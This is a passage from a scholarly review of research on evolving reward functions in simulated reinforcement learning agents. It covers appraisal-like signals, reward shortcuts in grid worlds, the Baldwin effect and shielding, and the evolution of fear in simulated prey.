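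The ingredients of the reward functions described the agent's learning history instead of hunger or thirst. They included how many times the agent had visited a state, the value it had learned to expect from an action, and its perceived distance from an estimated goal. Reward functions in the first generation combined these ingredients at random. In each later generation, the fittest agents survived, and mutation and crossover changed the reward functions of the others.

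The researchers then examined the best reward functions and reduced them to a few basic signals. In the table, r̂(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the external reward for taking action a in state s, Q(s, a) is its prediction of long-term reward, P̂(s′ | s, a) is its estimate of the chance that a leads to s′, and n(s) is the number of times it has observed s.

| Signal | What it measures | In symbols |
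|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The external reward the agent expects from an action now | r̂(s, a) |
| Value | The long-term value of the action | Q(s, a) |
| Advantage | How good the action is compared with the best one available | Q(s, a) − max Q(s, b), over all actions b |
| Predictability | How likely the action was to lead where it did | P̂(s′ \| s, a) |
| Novelty | How new the state is to the agent | a quantity that depends on n(s) |

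Suppose an agent expects a long-term reward of 5 from going left and 3 from going right. Going right then has an advantage of −2. If going right has led to the same neighbouring square eight times out of ten, and does so again, its predictability is 0.8. A reward function that uses all five signals multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Depending on the sign of its weight, the novelty signal can draw an agent towards unfamiliar places or keep it away from them.

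A predictability signal, for example, can make up for poor perception. If an agent can't tell two squares apart, its actions there seem to have erratic results. An agent with a positive weight on predictability would tend to avoid these squares, much as the agent in Sorg and colleagues' experiment avoided the dark room.

A weighted sum of the five signals could reproduce the evolved reward functions, apart from constants that hardly affected behaviour, and it reached a similar fitness. This is evidence on the fourth condition because it suggests that the signals themselves made the programs successful, rather than something that came along with them.

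Sequeira and colleagues also tried the signals in worlds modelled on the video game *Pac-Man*, which were much larger and more complex than the foraging worlds. They sampled many sets of weights for the five signals and kept the best, rather than evolving reward functions again. The resulting agents did better than agents that learned only from the external reward. Because the weights were new, the test shows that the signals were useful in a second kind of world, but not that an evolved reward function worked there unchanged.

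### Did emotional appraisal emerge?

*Appraisal theory* holds that emotions arise from a person's evaluations of events. For example, someone who hears glass break downstairs at night judges whether the sound is unusual, whether it is bad, whether it threatens anything they care about, and whether they could cope with a burglar. Together, these judgments produce fear. If they remember that the cat is in the kitchen, the judgments change, and the fear may turn into annoyance.

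Sequeira and colleagues compared their five signals with five themes that the psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Klaus Scherer identified in such evaluations: novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, motivational bases, power and coping, and social dimensions. Novelty appears on both lists. The fitness signal registers an immediate gain, as pleasantness does. Value and advantage measure how well an action serves the agent's aims, which is close to the theme of motivational bases. Predictability is somewhat related to coping, because an agent that can't foresee the results of its actions has little control over them. None of the signals concerns other agents, so the social theme has no counterpart.

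The ingredients account for much of this likeness. The agent's learning algorithm already predicts long-term value, and one subtraction turns that prediction into advantage. The fitness signal is an estimate of the reward that the experimenters supplied, and Sequeira and colleagues count only four signals as new. Visit counts were among the ingredients, and a learner that builds a model of its world already estimates where its actions lead. Evolution selected and combined these quantities but did not have to discover how to measure them.

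The same researchers had already used several ingredients of the genetic programming search under the names of emotional appraisals. In *Learning by Appraising* (2014), Sequeira, Melo and Paiva built four reward features by hand from appraisal theory and searched only for the best weights. According to *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019), novelty there depended on how often the agent had tried an action in a state, goal relevance on an estimated distance to the most valuable state, and valence on the value function. The genetic programming search also used visit counts, distance to a goal and learned values. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* also objects that the hand-built features are standard reinforcement learning techniques under new names, such as a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions that is called an "appraisal of novelty".

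That objection concerns the hand-built features, but it also matters for the evolved signals. If ordinary reinforcement learning quantities already resemble appraisals, a search through them will probably produce some signals that resemble appraisals, whatever it selects for. The study would be stronger with a comparison, for example a test of whether five quantities drawn at random from the same ingredients match the themes of appraisal theory any less well.

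Sequeira and colleagues also judged the match themselves, by analysing what each signal measures, and the themes are broad enough to fit very different quantities. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses six appraisals designed to match the theory. Its "novelty" measures how far the agent's choice of action departs from indifference, so it is low for an untrained agent in a place it has never seen, because the agent has no preference among its actions. Measured by a count of visits, the same place is as novel as possible.

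Outside judges would help with part of this problem. In *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, a neural network found eight patterns in an agent's unlabelled experiences, and human observers rated them for pleasure, arousal and dominance. The observers largely agreed with one another, and their ratings were consistent with accounts from experimental psychology. People can read emotion into many things, but these observers had not designed the system.

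Sequeira and colleagues can reasonably reply that appraisal theory did not guide their search, which rewarded programs only for the prey that agents caught, and that they made the comparison afterwards. The search also rejected ingredients, such as distance to a goal, which had served as goal relevance in the hand-built version but is not among the five signals. They could add that the ingredients are common to most reinforcement learning algorithms because any learner needs to know how good, how likely and how familiar things are. Psychologists studying people may have arrived at a similar list because emotions help with the same problems.

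The reply supports a modest conclusion, that signals of the kind appraisal theorists describe help a learner with limited perception. The abstract's wording is similar: the results "point towards" the hypothesis. The title's stronger claim, that emotional appraisal signals *emerged*, is less secure. Evolution produced a preference for some of the agent's own learning statistics over others, but the researchers supplied both the statistics and the emotional vocabulary. Whether a signal that resembles an appraisal should be named after an emotion is a separate question.

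Evolution can also work with simpler components than a list of ready-made evaluations. In *Evolutionary computation for bottom-up hypothesis generation on emotion and communication*, Hesp, Heerebout and Phaf (2021) did this by evolving the neural networks that control agents among food and predators. Any emotion-like state in such a network is harder to find, but its designers are less likely to have put it there.

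In Eureka, a 2023 system, Ma and colleagues had large language models write reward functions as code and improved the code by evolutionary search. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, notes that the resulting rewards outperformed expert-written ones on most of their tasks. As in genetic programming, selection determines which programs survive, but the variation comes from a model trained on human writing. If such a system gave a simulated animal a penalty for approaching predators, the idea could have come from what people have written about fear, so the penalty would be very weak evidence that selection tends to produce fear.

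### A new task and a free shortcut

The Pac-Man agents had new weights, so that test leaves open what happens to a reward function that stays fixed when the world changes. Metoyer tested this with rewards built on needs. An agent in a small grid world of keys, doors and boxes had four needs, which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing something. Each need h starts at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. Together they make up a drive:

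V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

At each step, the agent receives the task reward plus the amount by which V falls. The search set twelve numbers, three for each need: the weight w, how much one event relieves the need, and how fast the need grows back.

Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each. One used CMA-ES, the evolutionary algorithm that Abrantes and colleagues had compared with EvER, and the other drew candidates at random. The searches used two training tasks and took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each, including a second round of tests for the finalists. He then froze the best reward from each search and trained new agents with it on both tasks and on KeyCorridor, which the searches had not used. The table gives the proportion of recent attempts that succeeded, averaged over all of training and over 20 runs.

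| Reward | KeyCorridor (new) | DoorKey (training) | UnlockPickup (training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by CMA-ES | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Found by random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Task reward and a bonus for new views | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Needs designed by hand | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

The frozen rewards transferred. Agents with only the task reward hardly ever solved KeyCorridor, while agents with the CMA-ES reward succeeded in nearly half of their attempts. A hand-designed reward did better still, but for this task Metoyer had specified which events matter: picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start. In UnlockPickup, where the important events were not specified, the hand-designed reward did much worse than the CMA-ES reward.

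The results also give little evidence that CMA-ES, the more sophisticated search, worked better than random search. On the training tasks, Metoyer found no reliable difference between the rewards the two searches produced. The three best candidates from CMA-ES all scored lower when he retested them on new random seeds, while the three from random search all scored higher. He suggests that only a few choices mattered, such as giving positive weights to picking things up and using doors, and that 120 random guesses were enough to get these right.

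Next, Metoyer changed a grid-world action that normally does nothing so that it reset all four needs to zero, and trained new agents on DoorKey with the reward that CMA-ES had found. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents reached with the task reward alone. Only 4 of 20 runs ended with an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 20 of 20 without this shortcut.

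The formula partly explains this. Under the CMA-ES reward, the first pickup fully relieves its need and earns 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16. That need never grows back, and neither do the needs for dropping things and using doors. An agent that presses the reset button at the first step immediately collects about 0.64, the most the needs can give in one attempt. After that, picking up the key or opening the door earns nothing from the needs, so the reward no longer guides the agent towards the goal.

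However, pressing the button is not a better strategy overall. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied a similar hand-designed reward with three needs. Each drive reward equals the fall in the drive, so the drive rewards in one attempt add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, and can never exceed the starting drive of 0.75. In all 200 sampled layouts of each of two tasks, some way of solving the task gave a total reward above 0.75, including the task reward. The best plans he found with the button available pressed it once or twice and still solved the task.

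The agents didn't find these plans. With the button, 2 of 80 runs on DoorKey ended with a solution, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and the agents' choices stayed close to random. So limiting how much reward a need can give does not prevent the failure, and neither does a reward function under which solving the task is best, because the learning algorithm may still not learn to solve it. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored success in every run.

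In the experiment that searched for rewards, the button did not exist during the search. No candidate reward could lose points for being easy to exploit, so the search could not distinguish robust rewards from fragile ones. Metoyer advises including foreseeable shortcuts in the search environments, because a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains".

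## Populations that inherit their rewards

In the searches described so far, the candidate reward functions formed the population, and the agents served only to test them. Other researchers have made the agents the population. Each agent inherits a rule for what is good and bad, learns how to get the good things, and, if it lives long enough to reproduce, passes the rule on much as an animal passes on its instincts. But agents can also inherit behaviour, and their rewards may then no longer favour what helps them survive.

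An animal needs a rule for turning what it senses into rewards because its senses don't directly measure how well it is doing. The review chapter *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution can turn sensory information into reinforcement signals that the animal generates for itself.

### Two networks in one agent

Ackley and Littman (1991), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, gave each simulated agent two small neural networks. The *evaluation network* takes in what the agent senses and returns one number for how good the situation is. The agent inherits this network's weights (connection strengths), which stay fixed throughout its life. The *action network* takes the same input and chooses a move. The agent also inherits this network's starting weights, but learning changes them.

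The reward at each step is the change in the evaluation:

reward = E(now) − E(one step ago)

For example, an evaluation network might have a positive weight for nearby plants and a negative one for nearby carnivores. If a step towards a plant raises the evaluation from 0.4 to 0.5, learning makes that move more likely in similar situations. If a carnivore comes closer during the same step and the evaluation falls to 0.3, learning makes the move less likely. The change in evaluation has the same form as a shaping reward with γ = 1, but a shaping reward is added to another reward. Here there is no other reward, so the evaluation network defines everything the agent learns to pursue.

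The world contains plants, carnivores, walls, and trees in which an agent can hide. Agents use energy to move and regain it by eating. Carnivores and collisions with walls damage an agent's health, and an agent dies when its health or energy reaches zero. There is no explicit fitness function, so selection depends on which agents survive and reproduce. Offspring inherit the parent's evaluation network and starting action network, but not what the parent learned during its life.

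Ackley and Littman found that populations lasted longer with both learning and evolution than with either alone, and longer with learning alone than with evolution alone. They published few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt their world on a 100-by-100 grid, filled in the missing settings and ran each kind of population 4,000 times. They measured how many steps passed before every agent died, stopping each run at 2,000 steps.

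| Population | Average survival (steps) | Runs with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed weights, no learning or evolution | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

These results agree with the original ranking, but evolution added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved alone. Agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents that moved at random. One likely reason is that mutations alter the networks from the start, while selection needs many generations to remove the harmful mutations, and 2,000 steps allow only a few.

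The type of policy also mattered. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations that only learned lasted 1,149 steps on average, longer than neural populations with both learning and evolution. The new experiments confirm that combining learning and evolution works, but they provide little evidence of how much an evolved evaluation contributes over the long run.

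### How good instincts can hide bad rewards

Ackley and Littman also let one successful population run far past their original time limit, until it died out. The effects they are best known for appeared in runs of more than 3 million steps, at least 1,500 times as long as the runs in the table.

Ackley and Littman's simulated world showed the *Baldwin effect*, the influence of learning on the course of evolution. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes the effect as two interacting loops, in which evolution adjusts a network's starting state so that it learns well, and learning affects which networks survive. In Ackley and Littman's world, behaviour that agents at first had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became inborn. An agent born with a tendency to approach plants doesn't have to learn it, so it eats sooner and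 is more likely to leave offspring. After enough generations, nearly all agents are born with the tendency.

The evaluation network then matters less to survival. A mutation might reverse one of its weights, so that the evaluation rises when a carnivore comes near. Early in the population's history, an agent with this mutation would learn to approach carnivores and would probably die young. Much later, an agent with the same mutation is born with a strong tendency to run away, and it may reproduce before learning has weakened that tendency much. The mutation survives, and others like it can accumulate. Ackley and Littman called this *shielding*, because a good action network protects a bad evaluation network from selection. The shielded genes *drift*, changing at random because the changes have little effect on how many offspring an agent leaves.

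The protection is probably incomplete, because a faulty evaluation still trains the agent in the wrong direction throughout its life. The harm depends on how fast the agent learns and how long it lives.

Because of shielding, running from carnivores is not enough to show that an agent has something like evolved fear. The agent may run out of inborn habit while its inherited evaluation network rates carnivores as neutral or even good. Reading the network's weights can reveal this, but a better test is to set the relevant weight to zero in some agents and compare how long they live with how long other agents live. If the change makes no difference, selection is not currently maintaining the weight.

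Whether a drifted weight still has a function is harder to settle. It doesn't meet the third and fourth of the five conditions, since differences in it no longer lead to differences in numbers of descendants, though its distant ancestors may have met both. One could say that the weight still has the function of keeping the agent away from carnivores but performs it badly, like a heart with a hole in it. Or one could say that it has lost the function, because past selection explains why agents have an evaluation network but not why this weight has its current value. The second answer seems better the longer the drift has gone on, but a defender of the etiological definition who accepts it has to say how recent the selection must be.

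This kind of shielding requires inherited behaviour. Kanagawa and Doya's prey start life with random neural networks, so they have no inborn skills that could make their inherited reward weights redundant.

### Inheriting needs

Ackley and Littman's result raised the question of how much behaviour genes should specify. Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues (2005) argued in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents* that genes should specify little, because an inborn response can become deadly when the world changes. They proposed that agents inherit a way of judging how actions affect the body, and learn the actions themselves. They use *valency* to mean how good or bad an action is for an agent, which psychologists usually call valence.

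Their agents are *homeostatic*, meaning that they have internal variables to keep near a target. Each agent has one or two drives, with ten levels from 0.1 to 1.0. At every step a drive decays by a tenth, and the agent's action adds 0.1, adds nothing or subtracts 0.1:

new level = 0.9 × old level + effect of the action

A helpful action raises the drive from 0.5 to 0.55, while a neutral one lets it fall to 0.45. At the target of 1.0, a helpful action exactly offsets the decay. The world consists only of actions and their effects on the drives, with no space, food or predators.

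The researchers compared three kinds of inheritance. In one model, the genes are a table that gives a reward for each change in a drive. In another, they are the weights of a small neural network that outputs a reward of −1, 0 or 1. Agents of both kinds use Q-learning for at least 10,000 cycles to learn which actions earn reward. In the third model, the genes contain the value of each action at each drive level, and the agent learns nothing. All three models used an explicit fitness score. After any learning was over, the researchers started the agent at the lowest drive level and scored how well it reached the target and stayed there.

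All three models produced perfect agents when there was one drive and effects did not change, although the learners needed fewer generations. With two drives and a fitness score that required the best action every time, evolution without learning had not found a perfect agent after 50,000 generations.

The gap widened when the researchers reversed the effects of the actions in every generation, so an action that had helped a parent harmed its child. The learners soon coped, but the average fitness of the agents with inherited action values stayed low and unstable. Even when the reversal happened only once every 600 generations, their fitness dropped suddenly each time.

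The learners coped because a fuller drive remained good throughout and only the means of filling it changed. Their genes encoded the reward for a fuller drive, and each agent learned how to fill it. The thirsty agents of Singh, Lewis and Barto benefited from the same division, with a built-in penalty for thirst and a learned route to the water. This division would fail if the world changed what was good for the body, for instance if a previously healthy drive level became dangerous. An agent with a fixed reward function would then learn to harm itself. Damoulas and colleagues did not test this case.

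The test also left out the main advantage of inborn behaviour, which is that an agent can avoid fatal mistakes without having to learn to. Agents could make any number of mistakes during their 10,000 cycles because scoring began afterwards, but in a world with carnivores a mistake can kill. The experiments therefore show that inherited rewards are better than inherited actions when the effects of actions change between generations and learning is safe. Inherited actions never did better in these experiments, though they came closest on the simplest task in an unchanging world. Shielding could still occur in a stable and dangerous world.

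Evolution isn't the only way to get a reward function for bodily needs. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derives one mathematically. If P is the probability that an agent in its present state will still be alive at the next step, the reward is

reward = log P

The probability of surviving many steps is the product of the probabilities for the separate steps, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which is what a reinforcement learner increases. (Since the steps depend on chance, the learner strictly increases a lower bound on the logarithm of its survival probability.)

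In Yoshida's example, an agent's battery level E ranges from 0 to 100, and the agent is safest at 60. Its reward from the battery is −(E − 60)²/1000, which is 0 at 60 and −1.6 at 20 or 100. Eating a harmful object halves the agent's chance of surviving the step, which lowers its reward by a further 0.69. Agents with this reward learned to survive.

A population under selection might evolve much the same reward function as Yoshida's agents have. An evolved agent and one of Yoshida's could then be alike in every present respect, including the discomfort-like penalty for a low battery. On the etiological account, the penalty would have the function of keeping the evolved agent alive, but it would have no selected function in Yoshida's agent, whose reward comes from a formula.

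### Rewards for winning, losing and cooperating

Ackley and Littman's agents shared a world but had no reason to help one another. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) asked which rewards selection favours when the goal involves another player. They used the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The learning agent controlled the right-hand paddle and saw only the pixels on the screen.

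The researchers divided the screen into three areas, one behind each paddle and one between them. A reward signal gave 0 or 1 at each step depending on which area the ball was in, so there were eight possible signals. They began with three random signals and trained a separate agent on each. After every million steps of training, they tested the agents for 100,000 steps, removed the worst signal for each goal and added two untried ones, until one signal was left per goal. For winning, the obvious signal survived, which gave 1 whenever the ball was behind the opponent.

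The cooperative goal was to keep each point going as long as possible. The surviving signal gave 1 when the ball was between the paddles or behind the opponent, so it also rewarded the agent for scoring. Agents with this signal averaged 187 steps per point, compared with 96 for random play. A signal that gave 1 only when the ball was between the paddles did equally well on average. Nothing in the surviving signal refers to helping the other player, and "cooperative" describes the goal the experimenters used for selection, not the reward.

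When selection favored losing, the surviving reward signal gave 0 everywhere. Selection kept this signal because the agent learned nothing from it. The agent lost about 1,340 points per test, while random play lost about 980.

The experiment defined fitness explicitly, and the agents learned all their behavior. It is weakest on inheritance, because there were only eight possible signals and the "mutations" amounted to trying the remaining ones. Only one paddle learned, so the experiment also doesn't show what would evolve if several agents with inherited rewards adapted to one another.

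### Rewards that change with experience

In all of these systems, an agent's own experience has no effect on the reward function that its offspring receive. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, removes this restriction. His simulated creatures, called Ents, live in a three-dimensional world where they eat plant-like organisms, mate and exchange various goods. Their reward is a weighted sum:

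reward = food eaten × θ₁ + offspring × θ₂ + pain × θ₃ + changes in four kinds of goods × θ₄ to θ₇

Bailey chose the starting values by hand, such as 0.3 for food and 1 for offspring. Coins, one of the goods, initially have no use but also earn 0.3 each.

An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward it should have collected from each source by each age. When it gives birth, the simulation compares the reward it has collected with this expectation. Suppose the expectation for its present age is 12 units of coin reward. If it has collected 15, the child's coefficient for coins goes up by a small fixed amount, and so does the child's expectation. If it has collected 9, both go down. Bailey calls this procedure RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. The reward function therefore changes from mother to child, while each Ent's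 behaviour changes continuously through learning.

This kind of inheritance is roughly *Lamarckian*, after the idea that parents pass on what they acquire in life. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) calls methods Lamarckian if each generation keeps the previous one's learned parameters, and Darwinian if each generation starts them afresh. In Bailey's simulation, parents pass on acquired changes to the reward itself.

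Bailey tested whether populations could change their behaviour in three ways:

- **Giving up a harmful habit.** The supply of coins rose from 10 every ten seconds to 107 or 150 by the 10,000th second. Ents that kept collecting them would have too little time to eat and reproduce. Learning with a fixed reward function can't solve this, because it makes the Ents better at collecting coins.
- **Doing more of something useful.** Coins became "vitamins" that added energy and made reproduction more likely. In other runs they became "poisons" with the opposite effects.
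- **Responding to something new.** A population that had never met coins, with a coin reward of only 0.001, encountered them for the first time.

Bailey ran the coin test with evolution, learning and reward updating switched on or off in six combinations, and required populations with RULE to survive at coin supplies where populations without it died out. He reports that the Ents gave up the harmful behaviour, increased the beneficial one and responded appropriately to the new items.

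Fitness is implicit, as in Ackley and Littman's world, but selection may have contributed little to the changes in reward. All Ents train and use a single shared policy, and no Ent observes its own reward coefficients. An Ent with a low coin reward therefore behaves just like one with a high coin reward in the same situation. Its rewards help to train the shared policy, but its own coefficient gives it no advantage. The coefficients vary and pass from mother to child, but it is hard to see how one variant could leave more copies because of its effect on its bearer, as the fourth condition requires.

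The process is closer to learning across generations. Ents that starve before reproducing pass nothing on, so the updates reflect the experience of those that did well enough to become mothers. Bailey compares the result to a majority vote on rewards.

Pain, the component most like an emotion, did not evolve with the others. It covers injuries, being bitten and dying early, and Bailey kept its coefficient constant as a reference point for the other components. The Ents' penalty for pain therefore fails the first of the five conditions, variation.

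## The evolution of fear in simulated prey

Unlike Bailey, Kanagawa and Doya let every part of the reward vary and pass from parent to child, and each of their agents learns its own policy. They used this design in two simulations, one in 2024 with only agents and food, and one in 2025 that added predators.

### Food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, start with 50 round agents in a walled rectangle scattered with food. Each agent moves with two motors, one on each side of its body, and turns by pushing harder on one side. Its range sensors cover the 120 degrees in front of it and detect the distance to the nearest object and whether it is food, a wall or another agent.

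Eating a food item gives an agent 1 unit of energy. Staying alive uses 0.001 units per step, and the motors use 0.00002 units for each unit of force, so an agent pushing as hard as it can uses more than twice as much energy on moving as on staying alive. As with the prey, an agent's risk of dying depends on its energy and age, and its chance of having a child depends on its energy. The parent gives 40 per cent of its energy to the child, which appears nearby. If the simulation finds no free spot there, the birth fails.

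The reward function has two inherited weights:

reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × motor force

Both weights start close to zero. Kanagawa and Doya expected w_food to become positive, like the pleasure of eating, and w_act to become negative, like fatigue.

At each birth, each weight changes by a random amount drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which produces mostly tiny changes and occasionally a very large one. With the settings used here, about one change in 80 is bigger than 1. After 300 births without selection, a weight that began near zero would be more than 6 away from it about half the time, if the simulation did not limit weights to between −10 and 10. The researchers ran a control in which weights mutated with no births or deaths to select among them. The weights first clustered around zero and then spread to the corners of the allowed range. A large evolved weight is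 therefore weak evidence of selection by itself, and finding the same sign in separate runs is stronger evidence.

The food weight passes this test. Each of five runs lasted 10.24 million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. In every run, nearly all of the last 5,000 agents had positive food weights, and most had weights above 4. By chance alone, five independent runs would all come out positive about once in 32 attempts.

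The evolved reward weight for movement was slightly negative in three runs, as expected, but strongly positive in the other two, meaning those agents had evolved to find movement rewarding for its own sake. This was surprising because movement uses a lot of energy in the simulation. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled that energy use in a preliminary test, all ten populations died out within about a million steps.

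Under this formula, an agent with w_act = 5 that pushes with a force of 80 earns 0.01 × 5 × 80 = 4 at every step. If its w_food is also 5, a meal earns it 5, but the average agent ate only about one item per 1,000 steps, so almost all of this agent's reward comes from running its motors. An agent with w_act = −0.1 and the same w_food loses 0.08 per step for the same push. A meal then offsets about 60 steps of hard travel, so the agent does best by pursuing nearby food.

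Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement helps newborns. A newborn has an untrained network and may not meet food for a long time, so it learns nothing from the food weight at first, while a movement reward gets it moving from the start. The same reward hinders the agent once it knows how to forage, and they conclude that a future model should let rewards change between childhood and adulthood. They did not test this explanation. The random-walk control is also consistent with selection having removed strongly negative movement weights, because agents penalized for moving starve, while leaving strongly positive ones in place.

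They then changed how much food there was and where it appeared:

| World | Average lifetime (steps) | Food eaten per step | Evolved food weight | Evolved movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 480 × 360 | 6,310 | 0.001 | positive, mostly above 4 | strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Small, 360 × 360 | 120,668 | 0.0045 | slightly positive, rarely large | no clear direction |
| Large, 480 × 480 | 5,718 | 0.0008 | positive | as in the baseline, but somewhat lower |
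| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | little change | little change |
| Food cluster that moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | 0.00096 | positive | mostly negative in all five runs |

The small world received as much food as the others in less space. Agents there lived about 19 times as long as in the baseline, and their weights hardly evolved, presumably because even an agent with a poor reward function found enough to eat. When the food moved from corner to corner, survival was about as hard as in the baseline, but an agent born in a good place could not prosper by staying there. Movement weights in that world evolved to be mostly negative. Selection on rewards was strongest where food was scarce and an agent had to learn to find it.

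The last two experiments of the 2024 paper added a second kind of food. Poor food gave 0.2 units of energy instead of 1, and its evolved reward weight ranged from negative to positive. Poisonous food cost the agents energy, yet in most runs they evolved a positive weight for it. They liked normal food more, and that was enough for them to survive. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that one main reward leads the evolution of the reward function while less important ones drift in many directions, including harmful ones. These results left open whether a reward for seeing predators would evolve like the weight for normal food or like the weight for poison.

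### Adding predators

The 2025 simulation keeps the two motors, the forward-facing sensors and the births and deaths that depend on energy. Its second species, the predators, lives by eating prey that touch a predator's mouth, an arc on the front of its body whose size the researchers can set. Predators use about ten times as much energy as prey. A prey animal's chance of having a child rises noticeably once it has about 30 units of energy, while a predator needs 260 or more. A prey animal's risk of dying climbs steeply when its energy falls below about 15. The researchers tuned these numbers so that both species would survive long enough to evolve.

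Both species inherit four weights, which start close to zero in the first generation:

reward = w_eat × food eaten + c × w_act × motor force + 0.1 × w_prey × s_prey + 0.1 × w_pred × s_pred

Here c is a small constant. The last term is again the reward for seeing a predator, and s_prey measures how near other prey are, on the same 0-to-1 scale as s_pred. For prey, w_prey is a social reward because it makes seeing their own kind pleasant or unpleasant.

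Take a prey animal with w_eat = 5, w_prey = 5 and w_pred = −10. At one step it drifts onto a piece of food with its motors off, while another prey animal is close by (s_prey = 0.6) and a predator is closer still (s_pred = 0.8). Its reward is

5 × 1 + 0 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−10) × 0.8 = 5 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 4.5

The reward from the meal far outweighs the fear at this step. But the animal eats rarely and sees the predator at every step until one of them moves away. If it stays and finds no more food, it receives −0.5 per step, and ten steps cancel the reward from the meal. Without its companion, it would lose 0.8 per step, and seven steps would be enough. A positive social weight offsets some of the fear, and a prey animal with a large social weight may stay near a predator to be with companions.

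Each animal updates its network every 1,024 steps using Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. The main runs lasted 10.24 million steps and produced 473 to 501 generations of prey, so parents were on average about 21,000 steps old when they had the child that continued the line, which is enough time for about 20 updates.

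*The evolution of fear-acquisition strategies under predation* (2024), which models when animals should inherit fear and when they should learn it, notes that many animals do both. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey inherit only a dislike of predators and learn only to avoid them, which makes the results easier to interpret.

### What evolved

Kanagawa and Doya ran the main setting five times, each with a different random seed, which determines the chance events in a run. Fear evolved in most runs. Negative predator weights were dominant in seeds 3 and 5. Positive weights, which reward prey for seeing predators, were more frequent in seeds 2 and 4, where prey also evolved a positive weight for seeing one another. Every run contained some prey with positive predator weights and some with negative ones.

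To see how this mixture arose, the researchers recorded every birth and drew the family tree of the prey. The full tree is too large to read, so a program cut it into smaller branches. The program started from a living animal, moved up to the first ancestor with more than 1,000 descendants, separated that branch, and repeated this until no such ancestor remained. In seed 1, the tree split into lineages with different habits. One gathered in groups and another fled from predators. The researchers located a lineage by finding the first sudden jump in w_pred among its ancestors.

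A weight indicates only what an animal would like to happen, so they also checked these habits in the animals' behaviour. They treated prey less than 10 units apart as linked, and all the animals connected by such links as one group. They left out animals within 60 units of a wall, where inactive prey tend to pile up. For fleeing, they compared the force of an animal's left and right motors when a predator was less than 60 units in front, which shows whether the animal was turning.

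Grouping and fear are connected, but the paper's versions describe the connection differently. An earlier version reported that the social reward evolved first, and that prey with a negative predator weight almost always descended from prey that already found other prey rewarding. The current version puts more emphasis on variation between lineages, with some evolving fear of predators and others attraction to them.

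Prey that evolved alongside predators with large mouths had more negative predator weights, meaning stronger fear, than prey facing predators with smaller mouths. In the earlier version, the average number of living prey fell from 308 with small mouths to 276 with medium ones and 263 with large ones. The difference in weights is better evidence that selection produced the fear than the sign of the weight in any single run, since drift would not make fear stronger specifically where predators are more dangerous.

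With less food, prey evolved a more negative reward for seeing one another, probably because a neighbour eats food that the animal could have had. Crowding can also prevent reproduction in these simulations, since a parent needs free space around it. Being near others helps against predators, but this benefit has to outweigh the lost food and chances to reproduce.

Another experiment in the earlier version prevented predators from evolving. Their offspring inherited reward weights that stayed close to zero, so they could still learn but had hardly any reward to learn from. They caught fewer prey and wasted more energy. Against these predators, prey evolved fear more directly, and most also evolved a dislike of other prey. This seems to conflict with the mouth experiment, where better hunters produced more fear. Kanagawa and Doya argue that grouping matters most when predators are skilled,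 while staying away is enough against poor hunters. Poor hunters are also easier to avoid, so the inherited penalty leads more reliably to behaviour that works.

They also compared each prey animal's predator weight with whether it was eaten and how many children it had. With clumsy predators, prey with higher predator weights were eaten more often, and among prey with positive weights, those with higher weights had fewer children. When predators could evolve, neither relationship appeared. The researchers suggest that skilled predators chase prey towards food, which would partly make up for the danger of being near them. So this analysis did not show that fearful prey were safer in the more lifelike setting, where both species evolved.

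The clearest sign that predators selected against fearless prey comes from a run with large mouths in which the prey population suddenly collapsed and the predators, left without food, died out after 2 million steps. The average predator weight among prey dropped sharply during the collapse, and Kanagawa and Doya infer that predators ate many of the prey with higher weights. The predators' weights for eating and for seeing prey were high just before they died out, which the researchers take as a sign that overly greedy predators are not stable in this world.

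### Pitfalls

Kanagawa and Doya tested whether prey evolve to dislike whatever harms them, not only predators. They replaced the predators with pitfalls, which stay in one place and damage any animal that runs into them. Prey could see the pitfalls and inherited a weight for the sight of them, as they had for predators. Fear of the pitfalls did not evolve, and the weight for them became positive.

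Liking the sight of pitfalls helped prey find food. Food appeared at random all over the world, but prey that avoided the pitfalls crowded into the safe areas and ate what was there, leaving food uneaten around the pitfalls. The researchers found that animals with higher pitfall weights had more offspring.

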